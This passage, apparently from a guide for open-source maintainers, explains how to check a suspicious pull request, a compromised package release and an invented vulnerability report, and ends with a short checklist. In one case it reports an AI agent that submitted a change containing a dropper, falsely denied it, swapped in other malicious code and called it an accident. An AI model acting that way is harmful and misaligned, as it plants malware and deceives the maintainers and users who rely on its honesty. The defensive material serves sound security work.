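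None of them would have caught the dropper in myNetwork, because all three trust the source. Somebody has to read that.

### A malicious pull request

The myNetwork dispute could have ended when the first person read the change. The dropper was visible from the moment the agent opened the pull request, before anyone had posted a warning, a denial or an endorsement, and Demir found it by reading the change. A maintainer who had read every line and asked why a crash fix needed to fetch a script could have closed the request without Demir's help and without knowing that the author was an AI model.

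Suppose the maintainer first hears of the problem from Demir's warning and opens the page after the agent has replaced the code. The maintainer can still find malicious code by reading the page, because the replacement was also malicious. A saved copy of the original commit would also show that Demir had described the code correctly, that the agent's denial was false, and that the later story about an accident is hard to believe.

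Running the code helped confirm the suspicion that reading it had already raised. Asking a known reviewer would have made the Lena Brandt account irrelevant. Comparing the package with its source would not have helped, because the project had not released the change.

### A suspicious package release

Once the attackers uploaded the new LiteLLM package at 10:52, anyone could have found the malicious file by comparing the package with the project's source. The comparison needed only public files and a few minutes.

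McMahon couldn't start with that comparison, because he had a frozen laptop and no reason to suspect LiteLLM. He could have tested the agent's explanation by searching the laptop for the encoded text, which he had already photographed when the investigation began at 11:13. If he or the agent had done this straight away, they might have found the package well before 11:40. They could then have compared it with GitHub and the fresh download within minutes, and his 11:58 email to PyPI might have gone out as much as half an hour earlier.

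He was right to download a fresh copy before accusing anyone in public, but he didn't need to do that before reporting to PyPI. He could have sent PyPI's staff the file's name and hash at 11:40 and let them check it themselves.

The TanStack releases would have been harder to identify as malicious, because a user who checked only the signature and the provenance record would have found both valid. Unpacking the package and reading the code that ran on installation was a better check, and waiting even one day before installing a new release would have protected most users from the six-minute attack.

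### An invented vulnerability report

Suppose the maintainers of a library that reads image files receive a report claiming that version 4.2 has a critical memory flaw in a function called read_palette_ext. It says an attacker can use a doctored picture to take over any program that opens it. The several-page report includes a demonstration program and a crash log.

The maintainer has little to pause, because the flaw, if it exists, is already in a version that people use. They acknowledge the report, save the attachments and reduce the text to one sentence: "opening this picture with version 4.2 writes past the end of a block of memory". Then they search the version 4.2 source for the function.

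If the function doesn't exist there or in any other release, the report is wrong as written, and the maintainer has spent ten minutes on it. Aniszczyk and colleagues put the usual time at one to eight hours. The reporter may have mixed up a name, so it is fair to ask once for the file, the line and the commit. Someone who has found a real flaw can easily provide them.

Suppose instead that the function exists. The maintainer finds that the demonstration program never calls the library. The program crashes in its own copy of the function, which lacks the real one's size check. The maintainer then opens the picture with the real version 4.2 inside a container and gets an ordinary error message. There is no fixed version to compare with, so the maintainer temporarily removes the library's size check and tries again. This time the library crashes, which confirms that the picture tests the right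 code and that the size check prevents the crash.

The maintainer closes the report with the commit, the command and the output, and offers to reopen it if the reporter sends a picture that crashes the real library. The maintainer can write that reply in two minutes, without calling the reporter a liar or claiming that the library is free of such flaws, which nobody has tested. If the reporter's agent answers with another long message but no new picture, the maintainer has nothing new to check and can leave the report closed.

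### For a maintainer working alone

A volunteer with one free evening can use a shorter version:

1. Don't merge or release anything tonight.
2. Save the commit's identifier and a copy of the code, or the package file and its hash. Save the discussion too.
3. Read every changed line, starting with whatever runs on installation. If a line starts a program, contacts the network or decodes hidden text and you can't see why, close the pull request. You don't have to prove anything to its author.
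4. If the problem is a published package, unpack it and look for files that aren't in the source.
5. Don't run it on your own computer. If you can't set up a throwaway machine without a network connection, don't run it.
6. Ignore how many accounts agree. Ask one person you already knew, or ask an AI model for line numbers and look at the lines yourself.
7. If a released package looks malicious, report it to the registry before you are certain.
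8. If a vulnerability report has no demonstration that works on your actual program, ask for one and go to bed.
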